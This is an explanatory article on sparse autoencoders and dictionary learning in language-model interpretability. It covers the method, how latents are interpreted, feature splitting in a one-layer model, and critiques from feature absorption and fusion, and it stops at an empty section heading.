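# Unanticipated structure found by sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

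## What a sparse autoencoder does and what would count as a discovery

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model, into simpler parts. It is a form of dictionary learning, a technique long used in signal processing. SAEs have been widely used since 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs.

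Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find, so its output could contain things they had not thought of. They credit SAEs with several findings of this kind. Whether that credit is justified, and how far, depends on how the method works, where human judgement enters, and what "unanticipated" means.

### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, which later layers use. The vector holds much of what the model has extracted from the text so far, but people can learn almost nothing from looking at the raw numbers.

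The natural first step is to study the numbers one at a time. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and a neuron often responds to more than one kind of thing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

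The linear representation hypothesis locates meaning elsewhere, in directions that may cut across many neurons. It holds that an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

in which each w is a direction (a list of numbers as long as x), each direction belongs to one feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". The best-known support is older than today's language models: in some systems that assign a vector to each word, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

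Superposition is a proposed way for a network to store more features than it has dimensions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, since a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely present together. The paper shows this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles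 and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains the untidy neurons of large models. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that larger models need more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total. The dispute matters for SAEs because superposition is the main reason to think a second network is needed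 to untangle the first.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activation vectors really are sparse sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from the vectors alone. An SAE makes the attempt in two steps. Its encoder turns the vector x into a set of strengths, one for each latent:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up learned directions in those strengths:

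x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, and m is usually much larger than the length of x. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which every active latent increases, and the number λ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, uses this version. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths on each input.

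A small case shows the machinery at work. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate superposition with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the same three can serve as a dictionary:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

In this example, the encoder uses these directions as its weights, with all offsets at zero, and the activation vector is x = (−1, 1.732). Taking the dot product of x with each direction gives −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the strengths are 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then computes 2 × d₂ = (−1, 1.732), which rebuilds x exactly from one of the three latents.

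The penalty matters because other combinations rebuild x just as well. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 also give x without error. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the sparse solution and 0.5 for this one, so training favours the sparse one. Training also shrinks the sparse solution's strength from 2 to 1.95, because the smaller penalty outweighs the tiny reconstruction error and brings the loss down to 0.1975. This shrinkage is a known defect of the penalty.

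The encoder in this example fails when more than one feature is present. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.866) and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which rebuilds a vector of half the right length. If all three are present equally, they cancel to (0, 0), and as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no features. Recovery depends on the model's features actually being sparse, which is an assumption built into the SAE.

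Real dictionaries are much larger. The biggest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. In each of their three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. We can't tell from the latents what the rest contained.

The loss doesn't measure whether a latent makes sense to a person or matches a direction that the model uses. In the toy case we can check the learned d's against the true w's, but in a language model the true ones are unknown, if they exist. It therefore helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature", even though most papers use "feature" for both.

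### The contrast with a linear probe

The older way to find a concept in a model is to train a linear probe. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents French collects passages, labels each one French or not French, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activation vectors. If the classifier succeeds on new passages, the activations contain information about whether the text is French. The researcher already knows what the probe's direction means because the labels defined it, and each new concept needs a new set of labels.

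*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes dictionary learning as the reverse of supervised probing, an unsupervised probe that presumes no property in advance. A poor score on a supervised probe also does not prove that a concept is missing. Shi and colleagues give the example of two sparse features stored at opposite ends of a single dimension. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as they grow rarer. An SAE needs no labels, but its latents are only numbered directions, and somebody has to find out afterwards what they respond to.

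### How a latent gets its meaning

Researchers usually begin interpreting a latent by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages on which the latent is most active. Templeton and colleagues studied one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, that fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out typing errors in general. Because it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, they concluded that it represented errors in code. At each step their interpretation was a guess that new inputs could refute, and any latent's name should be treated the same way.

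A latent's name is less reliable when it is based only on the examples that activate the latent most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that is active only on apostrophes but inactive on many of them, and two other latents that cover apostrophes in particular contractions. The most famous latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on more than its name suggests. Its strongest activity is almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but according to the reading notes *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the time it is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also report that its weaker activity extends to other landmarks. To avoid relying on the strongest examples, Bricken and colleagues sampled passages evenly across the whole range of a latent's activity. One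 of them then scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it, and the median latent scored 12 out of 14.

People cannot read millions of latents, so language models now do most of the interpreting. In automated interpretation, one model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description. A model then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on passages it has not seen. Bricken and colleagues collected 540 such predictions for each latent and scored the description by how well they correlated with the true activity. Lamsiyah and colleagues also call for testing near-miss passages, where a slightly wrong description would lead to wrong predictions, and for checking that the description does not fit unrelated latents equally well.

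Both methods concern what activates a latent, while steering tests what the latent does. The researcher fixes the latent's strength at a chosen value while the model runs, then observes the output. With the code-error latent forced to three times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a correct program with an invented error message. With the latent forced strongly negative, it responded to a faulty program with the output a working one would have produced. This match between what activates the latent and what it does is good evidence, because SAE training doesn't use the model's output and so could not have built the match in.

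Steering results can still mislead. Replacing the activation vector with an edited reconstruction also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the resulting damage can be mistaken for an effect of the latent. Adding only the change, (new strength − old strength) × dᵢ, to the original vector avoids this. Even a clean edit may act through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use, a possibility that Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate with a worked counterexample. Steering shows that a direction *can* control the output, but not that the model normally uses it.

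### Where human expectation can enter

Calling SAEs "unsupervised" is accurate about the loss and says little about the rest of the research. Expectation can enter at three stages.

People choose the layer, the training text, the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, and these choices affect what can appear in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. A larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad one, which is called feature splitting. The decoder adds up straight directions, so a curved structure, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week, can appear only in pieces. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory numerical measure of a good dictionary, so they relied partly on whether the latents seemed interpretable when they inspected them,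 which favours dictionaries that people can already understand.

Researchers' expectations probably have the most influence when they choose which latents to examine. Templeton and colleagues could not inspect millions of latents, so their main strategy was to write prompts about a concept of interest and see which latents responded. Sometimes they had Claude generate the prompts, for instance examples of AIs pretending to be good. For one latent, they fitted a classifier to a small labelled set of secure and vulnerable code, which reintroduced the labels that SAE training does not use. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked their detailed cases for ease of analysis. A search that starts from a chosen concept can show that a latent for deception exists, but not that the SAE brought deception to anyone's attention.

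People and language models both describe latents with words they already have, so a latent that tracks something unfamiliar will tend to get the nearest familiar name, or a low score and no further attention.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

Writers on SAEs use words like "unknown" and "unexpected" for claims of very different strength.

The weakest is that a finding is *label-free*, meaning that no one supplied labels for the concept during training. This is true of every latent in every SAE, and the training procedure is enough to show it, provided that no one used labels to find the latent. But it does not establish that the structure belongs to the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, among other methods, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A label-free finding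 needs a comparison with such a network before it counts as a finding about the model.

A stronger claim is that the structure was *unexpected*, meaning that researchers did not think the model contained it or did not think it played the role it plays. The concept itself may be ordinary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts, and they use "unknown" in roughly this sense. Their example is a researcher who knows what surprise is but had no idea that it predicts clicks on headlines. Evidence that a structure was unexpected has to come partly from outside the network. It should include some record of what people believed beforehand, such as earlier papers or a written prediction, and a search that did not start from the answer. An audit by people who do not know what is wrong with a model is a good example of such a search. Recollections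 of having been surprised are weaker evidence, since a structure looks different once it has a name. Some famous results were never presented as unexpected. Templeton and colleagues, for example, write that the existence of their safety-relevant latents should not surprise anyone.

The strongest claim is that the structure was *conceptually new*, meaning that humans had no concept for it before the SAE found it. Nothing rules this out in principle. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as properties that people understand, because a system like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might find a chemical structure that nobody at first recognises. Supporting the claim would take unusual evidence. The best description in existing terms should fail to predict the latent's activity, but the latent should still recur when someone trains a fresh dictionary or a fresh model, and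 steering it should have consistent effects. Eventually somebody should be able to state the new concept and use it to predict the latent's activity on unseen inputs.

Automated interpretation is poor at finding such cases because it scores a latent by how well a verbal description predicts its activity, so an unfamiliar concept gets the same low score as noise. A low score can also be premature, since Bricken and colleagues mention latents that made no sense at first but became clear on closer study. A latent is also not a discovery merely because the concept it tracks lacks a name. English has no term for "apostrophes outside certain contractions", for example, but a latent that tracks them is a new combination of familiar concepts.

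## Feature splitting in a one-layer model

The term "feature splitting" comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small language model. One of the larger dictionaries contained a narrow latent that nobody on the team could explain at first, and they documented fairly well how they worked it out.

### The model and its dictionaries

The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. It has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a block of 512 neurons. It learned from 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. The activation vectors here are the outputs of the neurons.

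A single layer makes latents easier to check. The model converts its neurons' activity directly and almost linearly into logits, the scores that determine how likely each possible next token is. The researchers could therefore calculate which next tokens a latent makes more or less likely. In a deeper model, later layers can transform a latent's effect in ways this calculation misses.

The researchers trained SAEs with 512, 4,096, 16,384 and 131,072 latents, each on about 8 billion activation vectors and with the same sparsity penalty weight. Most of their detailed work concerns the SAE with 4,096 latents. They set aside 168 of its latents that never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 that fired less than once per million tokens. They also trained a second model that differed only in its random initialization, to see which latents would reappear.

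### Three latents for base64

Base64 is a way of writing data, such as an image, in 64 ordinary characters: capital and small letters, digits, "+" and "/". The result looks like gibberish. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on every token of a base64 string and makes tokens such as "zc" and "Ct" more likely to come next. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together cover the same tokens, and in the 16,384-latent dictionary, many more do.

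It was not obvious why there were three latents. Joshua Batson, a core contributor to the study who posts as thebasepoint (2023), wrote the day after publication that the team had suspected that countless latents were bugs, and described these three as a favourite finding.

Two of the latents were fairly easy to interpret, since one fires mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. They make nearly the same next tokens likely, except that the digit latent gives the ten digits much lower scores. This difference comes from the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so Bq89mp becomes Bq, 89 and mp, never Bq, 8, 9 and mp. If a digit stands alone as a token, the next token therefore cannot be a digit, even though in a random string a digit should be as likely after another digit as anywhere else. The model had learned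 this regularity, and the larger dictionary has a separate latent for it.

The remaining latent fired on some base64 strings and not on others, with no visible rule. Then Brian Chen, another member of the team, noticed that it fired strongly on "ICAg", which is what three spaces look like in base64. The paper gives the clue in its doubled form, the token ICAgICAg, which stands for six spaces. The encoding is easy to check by hand. A computer stores a space as the eight bits 00100000. Base64 takes three characters at a time, which makes 24 bits, and cuts them into four groups of six:

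00100000 00100000 00100000 → 001000 000010 000000 100000

The four groups represent the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32. Base64 uses 0 to 25 for the capital letters and 26 to 51 for the lowercase letters, so the numbers become I, C, A and g.

The clue suggested that the latent fired when a base64 string encoded ordinary text rather than an image or other binary data. Chen decoded the examples on which it fired, and according to thebasepoint every one was readable text, usually fragments of code. Bricken and colleagues make a slightly narrower claim in the paper. They compared the strongest examples for all three latents, and only those of the unexplained latent contained stretches that decode to ASCII, the basic character code for English text.

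Within each example, the team picked the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. Such a search will sometimes find text by luck, since four random base64 characters decode to three printable ones about 5% of the time. But luck should have produced just as much text for the letter and digit latents, and the search found less for them.

A latent in a one-layer model could separate base64-encoded ASCII text from other base64 data by responding to common fragments, without the model decoding base64. Every ASCII character starts with a 0 bit, so the first of each four base64 characters has to be a capital letter or one of the letters a to f. Common sequences such as runs of spaces also produce the same fragments repeatedly. If the latent only responds to fragments like these, "base64 that encodes ASCII" would accurately describe where it fires but overstate what the model computes.

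Other evidence also suggests that this family of latents belongs to the model and not just to one SAE. The letter latent has a close counterpart in the second model, and the activity of the two has a correlation of 0.85. The most similar single neuron in the first model has a correlation of only 0.18 with the letter latent, and it also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The researchers also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and found its latents much harder to interpret.

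Arabic script is similarly split between latents. The main one does not fire on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", but another Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. Anyone who studied only the main latent would see unexplained gaps in its activity.

### From mathematics to machine learning and field theory

Other splits follow subject matter. The smallest dictionary has a latent that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and makes nouns that fit that context more likely to come next. In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, Bricken and colleagues found more specialized versions of this latent, which promote narrower sets of nouns.

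| Dictionary size | Text in which the latent fires | Next words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

To link latents across dictionaries, the researchers needed a similarity measure that gives a high score when a narrow latent is part of a broad one. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity are proportional, does this badly when computed over all tokens. For example, if a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on ten of them, their cosine similarity is only about 0.32. The researchers therefore computed the similarity twice, once on the tokens where one latent fires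 and once on the tokens where the other does, and kept the higher value, which is 1 in this example. They linked two latents when this value exceeded about 0.4.

Some broad latents split as the dictionary grows, but a latent in a larger dictionary can also be linked to several latents in a smaller one, so the resulting diagram is not a tree. A larger dictionary therefore does more than subdivide existing categories, and may draw some of the boundaries in new places. The exact number of links means little because the researchers chose the 0.4 threshold partly to keep the diagram readable.

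### A hundred latents for one word

In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. The researchers found similar families for "a", "of" and punctuation marks such as full stops. They write that they had not expected this when they began.

Small dictionaries presented the opposite puzzle. Many of their strongest latents fire on a single token wherever it occurs, such as a "P" at the start of a word, even though a model could learn what usually follows a given token without using neurons. Larger dictionaries have many latents for "P", each tied to a different context and with different effects on the next token. The researchers concluded that the model had never had a general "P" feature, and that the small dictionary had combined the specific ones. Their similarity measure did not pick out the narrower latents in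 this case, and the researchers found them by inspection.

The "the" latents raise the question of whether the model itself represents "the in physics" as one thing. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, sets out two possibilities. The model may represent "the" and "physics" separately and combine them as needed, in which case the pairs are an artifact of the SAE. Or the model may have a separate feature for the pair, which the SAE correctly finds. The sparsity penalty gives some reason to favor the first possibility, because describing a token with one latent is sparser than describing it with two.

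Bricken and colleagues nevertheless believe that the model has features for at least some pairs. With separate features for "the" and for physics, the model would have to add two effects, one favouring words that follow "the" and one favouring words common in physics. A feature for "the" in physics text can add a further effect, which allows sharper predictions.

This is a good reason for a model to learn such features, but the predictions in the table do not show that it did. If the model represented "the" and "machine learning" separately, an SAE latent that fired only when both were present could learn the sum of their two directions. That sum would also make "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Showing that the model learned a feature for the pair would require a prediction that the sum could not produce.

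### The conjecture of an idealised set

To explain all these cases, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an SAE would return if its dictionary had no size limit. Many of these features form groups with similar directions. A dictionary too small to include them all would summarise them with fewer, broader latents. The three base64 latents would then be a more detailed summary than the single one, and might split further in a larger dictionary.

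The conjecture also explains why related latents have similar directions. Features that predict similar next tokens should have similar effects on the neurons. The letter and digit latents fit this well, since they raise the probability of the same next tokens, except for digits. The researchers mapped the directions from the three smallest dictionaries in two dimensions, placing nearby directions close together. Latents for base64 and for Arabic script formed tight clusters on this map.

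If the conjecture is right, the choice of dictionary size matters less. A small dictionary would give a usable overview, and researchers could use a larger one wherever they wanted detail. This would be especially useful for large models, whose full set of features might be too big to list.

The study doesn't show that the idealised set exists, though. Every increase in size produced more latents, including rarer ones. When the team replaced the neurons' activity with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide. With 131,072 latents it kept 94.5%, so 32 times as many latents recovered about three quarters of what had been missing. One would expect this if there were a very long list of increasingly rare features, but also if there were no final list.

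Bricken and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves, suggesting that some features may be manifolds, continuous shapes that no particular number of separate directions uniquely describes. An SAE could keep splitting such a shape into smaller pieces as its dictionary grew, and there might be no true number of features. Later researchers have tested this conjecture more directly.

### What was surprising and what already had a name

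The concepts in these examples were all familiar. Programmers know base64 and ASCII, and a mathematician would recognise the subject headings in the table. Finding base64 in the model was also unsurprising, because the same group had earlier found a single neuron for it in other one-layer models. Base64 latents appeared so reliably that the team used them to check whether an SAE had trained properly.

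Splitting also had a precedent. Anthropic researchers had seen a neuron for hexadecimal text, another way of writing data in ordinary characters, replaced in larger models by separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. They had also found neurons for the German word "die", as distinct from the English one. The new findings in 2023 were that a similar division appeared when the dictionary grew but the model stayed the same, and that it produced so many latents for common words.

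The ASCII latent was probably unexpected. Bricken and colleagues ask "who would have known" that models distinguish between kinds of base64 strings, and contrast their result with methods that look for what researchers already expect. They don't cite a prediction written down beforehand, so the only evidence that they were surprised is their own recollection. But the order of events supports their account. They found the latent without looking for one that separates encoded text from other encoded data, and for a time they couldn't explain it. They then found the clue and checked it with the decoder.

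The researchers' expectations still helped determine which latent got this attention. The unexplained latent stood out because it belonged to a family they already knew well, and because there were three base64 latents when one seemed enough. Explaining it also required an existing decoder and someone who could recognise three encoded spaces.

The clustering of directions is the best-documented surprise. In their earlier work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues mostly pictured features as spreading apart to reduce interference, like the corners of the pentagon, though they briefly considered related features that clump together. Bricken and colleagues, who include some of the same people, write that the new results persuaded them that the earlier picture lacked something crucial. This finding concerns how the model arranges its features, and it needed no unfamiliar concept.

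Some of the team's findings were as much about the tokenizer or the training text as about the model. The digit latent drew attention to information the tokenizer leaks about the next token. Another latent fires mostly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The researchers worked out from how often it fires that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal.

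thebasepoint makes a broader claim, that nearly all the latents the team suspected of being bugs turned out to show something surprising and subtle about the model. That probably goes too far. The paper describes the very rarely active latents, of which the 4,096-latent dictionary has 292, as apparently an artefact of SAE training, and almost none of them are interpretable. The claim is more plausible for the latents that the team chose to study closely.

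A finding like the ASCII latent is also easy to miss when language models write the descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists a latent from a dictionary of about 16,000 for Google's much larger Gemma 3 12B. One language model described it as "base64 encoding", and another described it as firing on long strings of letters and digits, such as codes and transaction numbers. Neither description covers what the strings might encode. Short labels like these could fit all three of the 2023 latents equally well.

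## Whether splitting reveals finer concepts or an artefact of sparsity

The narrow latents that feature splitting produces in a larger dictionary may match real, fine-grained features of the model, as the conjecture of an idealised set of features implies. Critics argue that these latents are artefacts of training, because an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by fusing features that often occur together.

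In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) made an early argument for fusion and interpreted the splitting in the one-layer model as a sign of it. Till also pointed out that a latent an SAE uses for a common combination is not available for anything else, so the dictionary may miss rarer features entirely.

### Six latents or nine

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of fusion, using a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes with one direction for each. A dictionary of six latents can have one per colour and one per shape. A dictionary of nine can have one per combination, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, but the first uses two active latents for each coloured shape and the second uses one.

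The sparsity penalty favours a single blue-square latent over separate latents for blue and square. Suppose that the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, and that both features are present at strength 1. With two separate latents, the strengths sum to 2. The activation vector is the sum of the two directions, so its length is √2, and a single blue-square latent with a direction of length 1 reconstructs it at a strength of about 1.41. The penalty falls by roughly 30% and the reconstruction is just as good. SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths also favour the combined latent, because it takes up one of the K places instead of two.

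The larger dictionary would have "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" in place of "blue", which looks exactly like feature splitting. Each new latent would have an obvious name, yet the larger dictionary would contain no information that the smaller one lacked. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents when separate but 100 when fused, which would explain why the narrow latents appear only when researchers enlarge the dictionary. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) took up Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* and found latents that combine several features.

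The example simplifies by treating each colour as either absent or present at full strength. If blue could be strong while square was weak, a single blue-square direction could not describe every case.

### Feature absorption

When one feature always implies another, an SAE can fuse them without any extra latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. In their main example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both facts has both features present on that word. With one latent for each feature, both should fire. But the SAE can also build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The "starts with S" latent then has an exception that its name doesn't indicate.

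Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by the same amount as in the blue-square example. On the word "short", the penalty is 2 with separate latents and about 1.41 with the fused latent, while on other S words it is 1 either way. The blue-square dictionary had to grow from six latents to nine, whereas absorption needs two latents before and after, so the penalty favours absorption even in a small dictionary.

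Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a share δ of the "starts with S" direction moves into the "short" latent. They leave the length of the fused direction free, which brings the cost down from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If every direction must have length 1, the cost is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Either way, training favours complete absorption.

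To test whether this happens in practice, they first trained SAEs on artificial data. Each input was a sum of up to four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, all at strength 1. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four directions perfectly. The researchers then changed only the second feature, so that it could appear only when the first did. The first latent now fired only when the first feature was present without the second, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

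Absorption was partial when the data were less tidy. When the strength of the first feature varied, its latent still fired alongside the second feature, but typically at about 0.2 instead of 1, and not at all when the first feature was weak. When the second feature could sometimes appear alone, the first feature's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features. In a slightly larger example with twelve features, an SAE that keeps only the largest strengths and has no penalty term also showed absorption.

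Chanin and colleagues studied a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, which gave a separate measure of the direction that carries first-letter information.

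In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, and a perfect classifier scores 1. But latent 6510 did not fire on the token "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired instead. The cosine similarity between latent 1085's direction and the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

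The researchers then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn on the word "short" and measured the change in the score of the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other 25. Latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model gets the first letter of "short" from the part of latent 1085 that points along "starts with S".

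Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including some they trained on two other models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. It also stops at layer 17, because after that the model has moved the first letter's information to a later token.

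Some splits are harmless because the latents together still cover the concept. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, one latent represents lowercase L and another represents capital L. A classifier that uses both identifies words beginning with L clearly better than one that uses either alone.

Absorption fits neither explanation of splitting neatly. The model presumably represents the word "short", so a latent for it captures a real concept. But the latent's direction also includes something extra, which leaves a gap in the general latent, and both the extra part and the gap are artefacts. The main Arabic latent in the one-layer model, which does not fire on the prefix "al-", may have the same kind of gap.

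The researchers could find these gaps because they already knew which words start with S. Without labels, people would probably treat a gap as part of the latent's meaning, and could mistake a side effect of the sparsity penalty for a subtle distinction in the model.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns parents to latents during training and lets a child latent fire only when its parent fires, so the parent stays active on the child's cases. Its SAEs match or beat the best existing designs on measures of absorption, which is further evidence that absorption depends on the SAE's design.

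### Stitching dictionaries and taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs can find canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

SAE stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by taking a latent from a larger one and adding its contribution to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the stitched reconstruction counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent. They can turn one dictionary into the other step by step by adding novel latents and swapping groups of reconstruction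 latents for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut, a latent counts as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. In the cases checked, latents below this threshold mostly reduced the error.

They applied the method to eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and adding these 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of the added latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's original error was 3.29 on text where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The gap for the 1,536-latent dictionary was half as big.

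These results count against both explanations in their pure form. The smaller dictionary left some things out, whereas Bricken and colleagues pictured a small dictionary as a coarse summary of everything. Adding latents from larger dictionaries also reduced the smaller dictionary's error, which would not happen if larger dictionaries only fused existing latents. The exact count of novel latents is less reliable. A latent that fuses three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, so the shortcut would label it novel even if the smaller dictionary had all three.

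Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". If latents only split, each narrow latent would have a single parent. The fusion of several latents into one may also be why the links that Bricken and colleagues drew between their dictionaries did not form a tree.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the first one's dictionary. The meta-SAE takes each latent's direction as input and is trained to reconstruct it from a few shared parts, called meta-latents. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active on each direction.

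The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, whose meta-latents stand for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, Ireland, and words that start with R, among others. The first-letter meta-latents are notable because they are the same kind of general feature that the latent for "short" absorbed in Gemma 2.

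To check the decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. So the large dictionary's directions contain parts that a much smaller dictionary learns independently.

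This shows that many latents are not atomic, but it doesn't show that they are *only* combinations. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The listed parts would also fit many other German-speaking physicists, so whatever distinguishes Einstein may lie in the remaining 45%. An Einstein latent could have a component of its own and also absorb several general ones, as "short" did. The parts may not be atomic either, because a sparsity constraint shaped them too.

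Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Training the same dictionary twice

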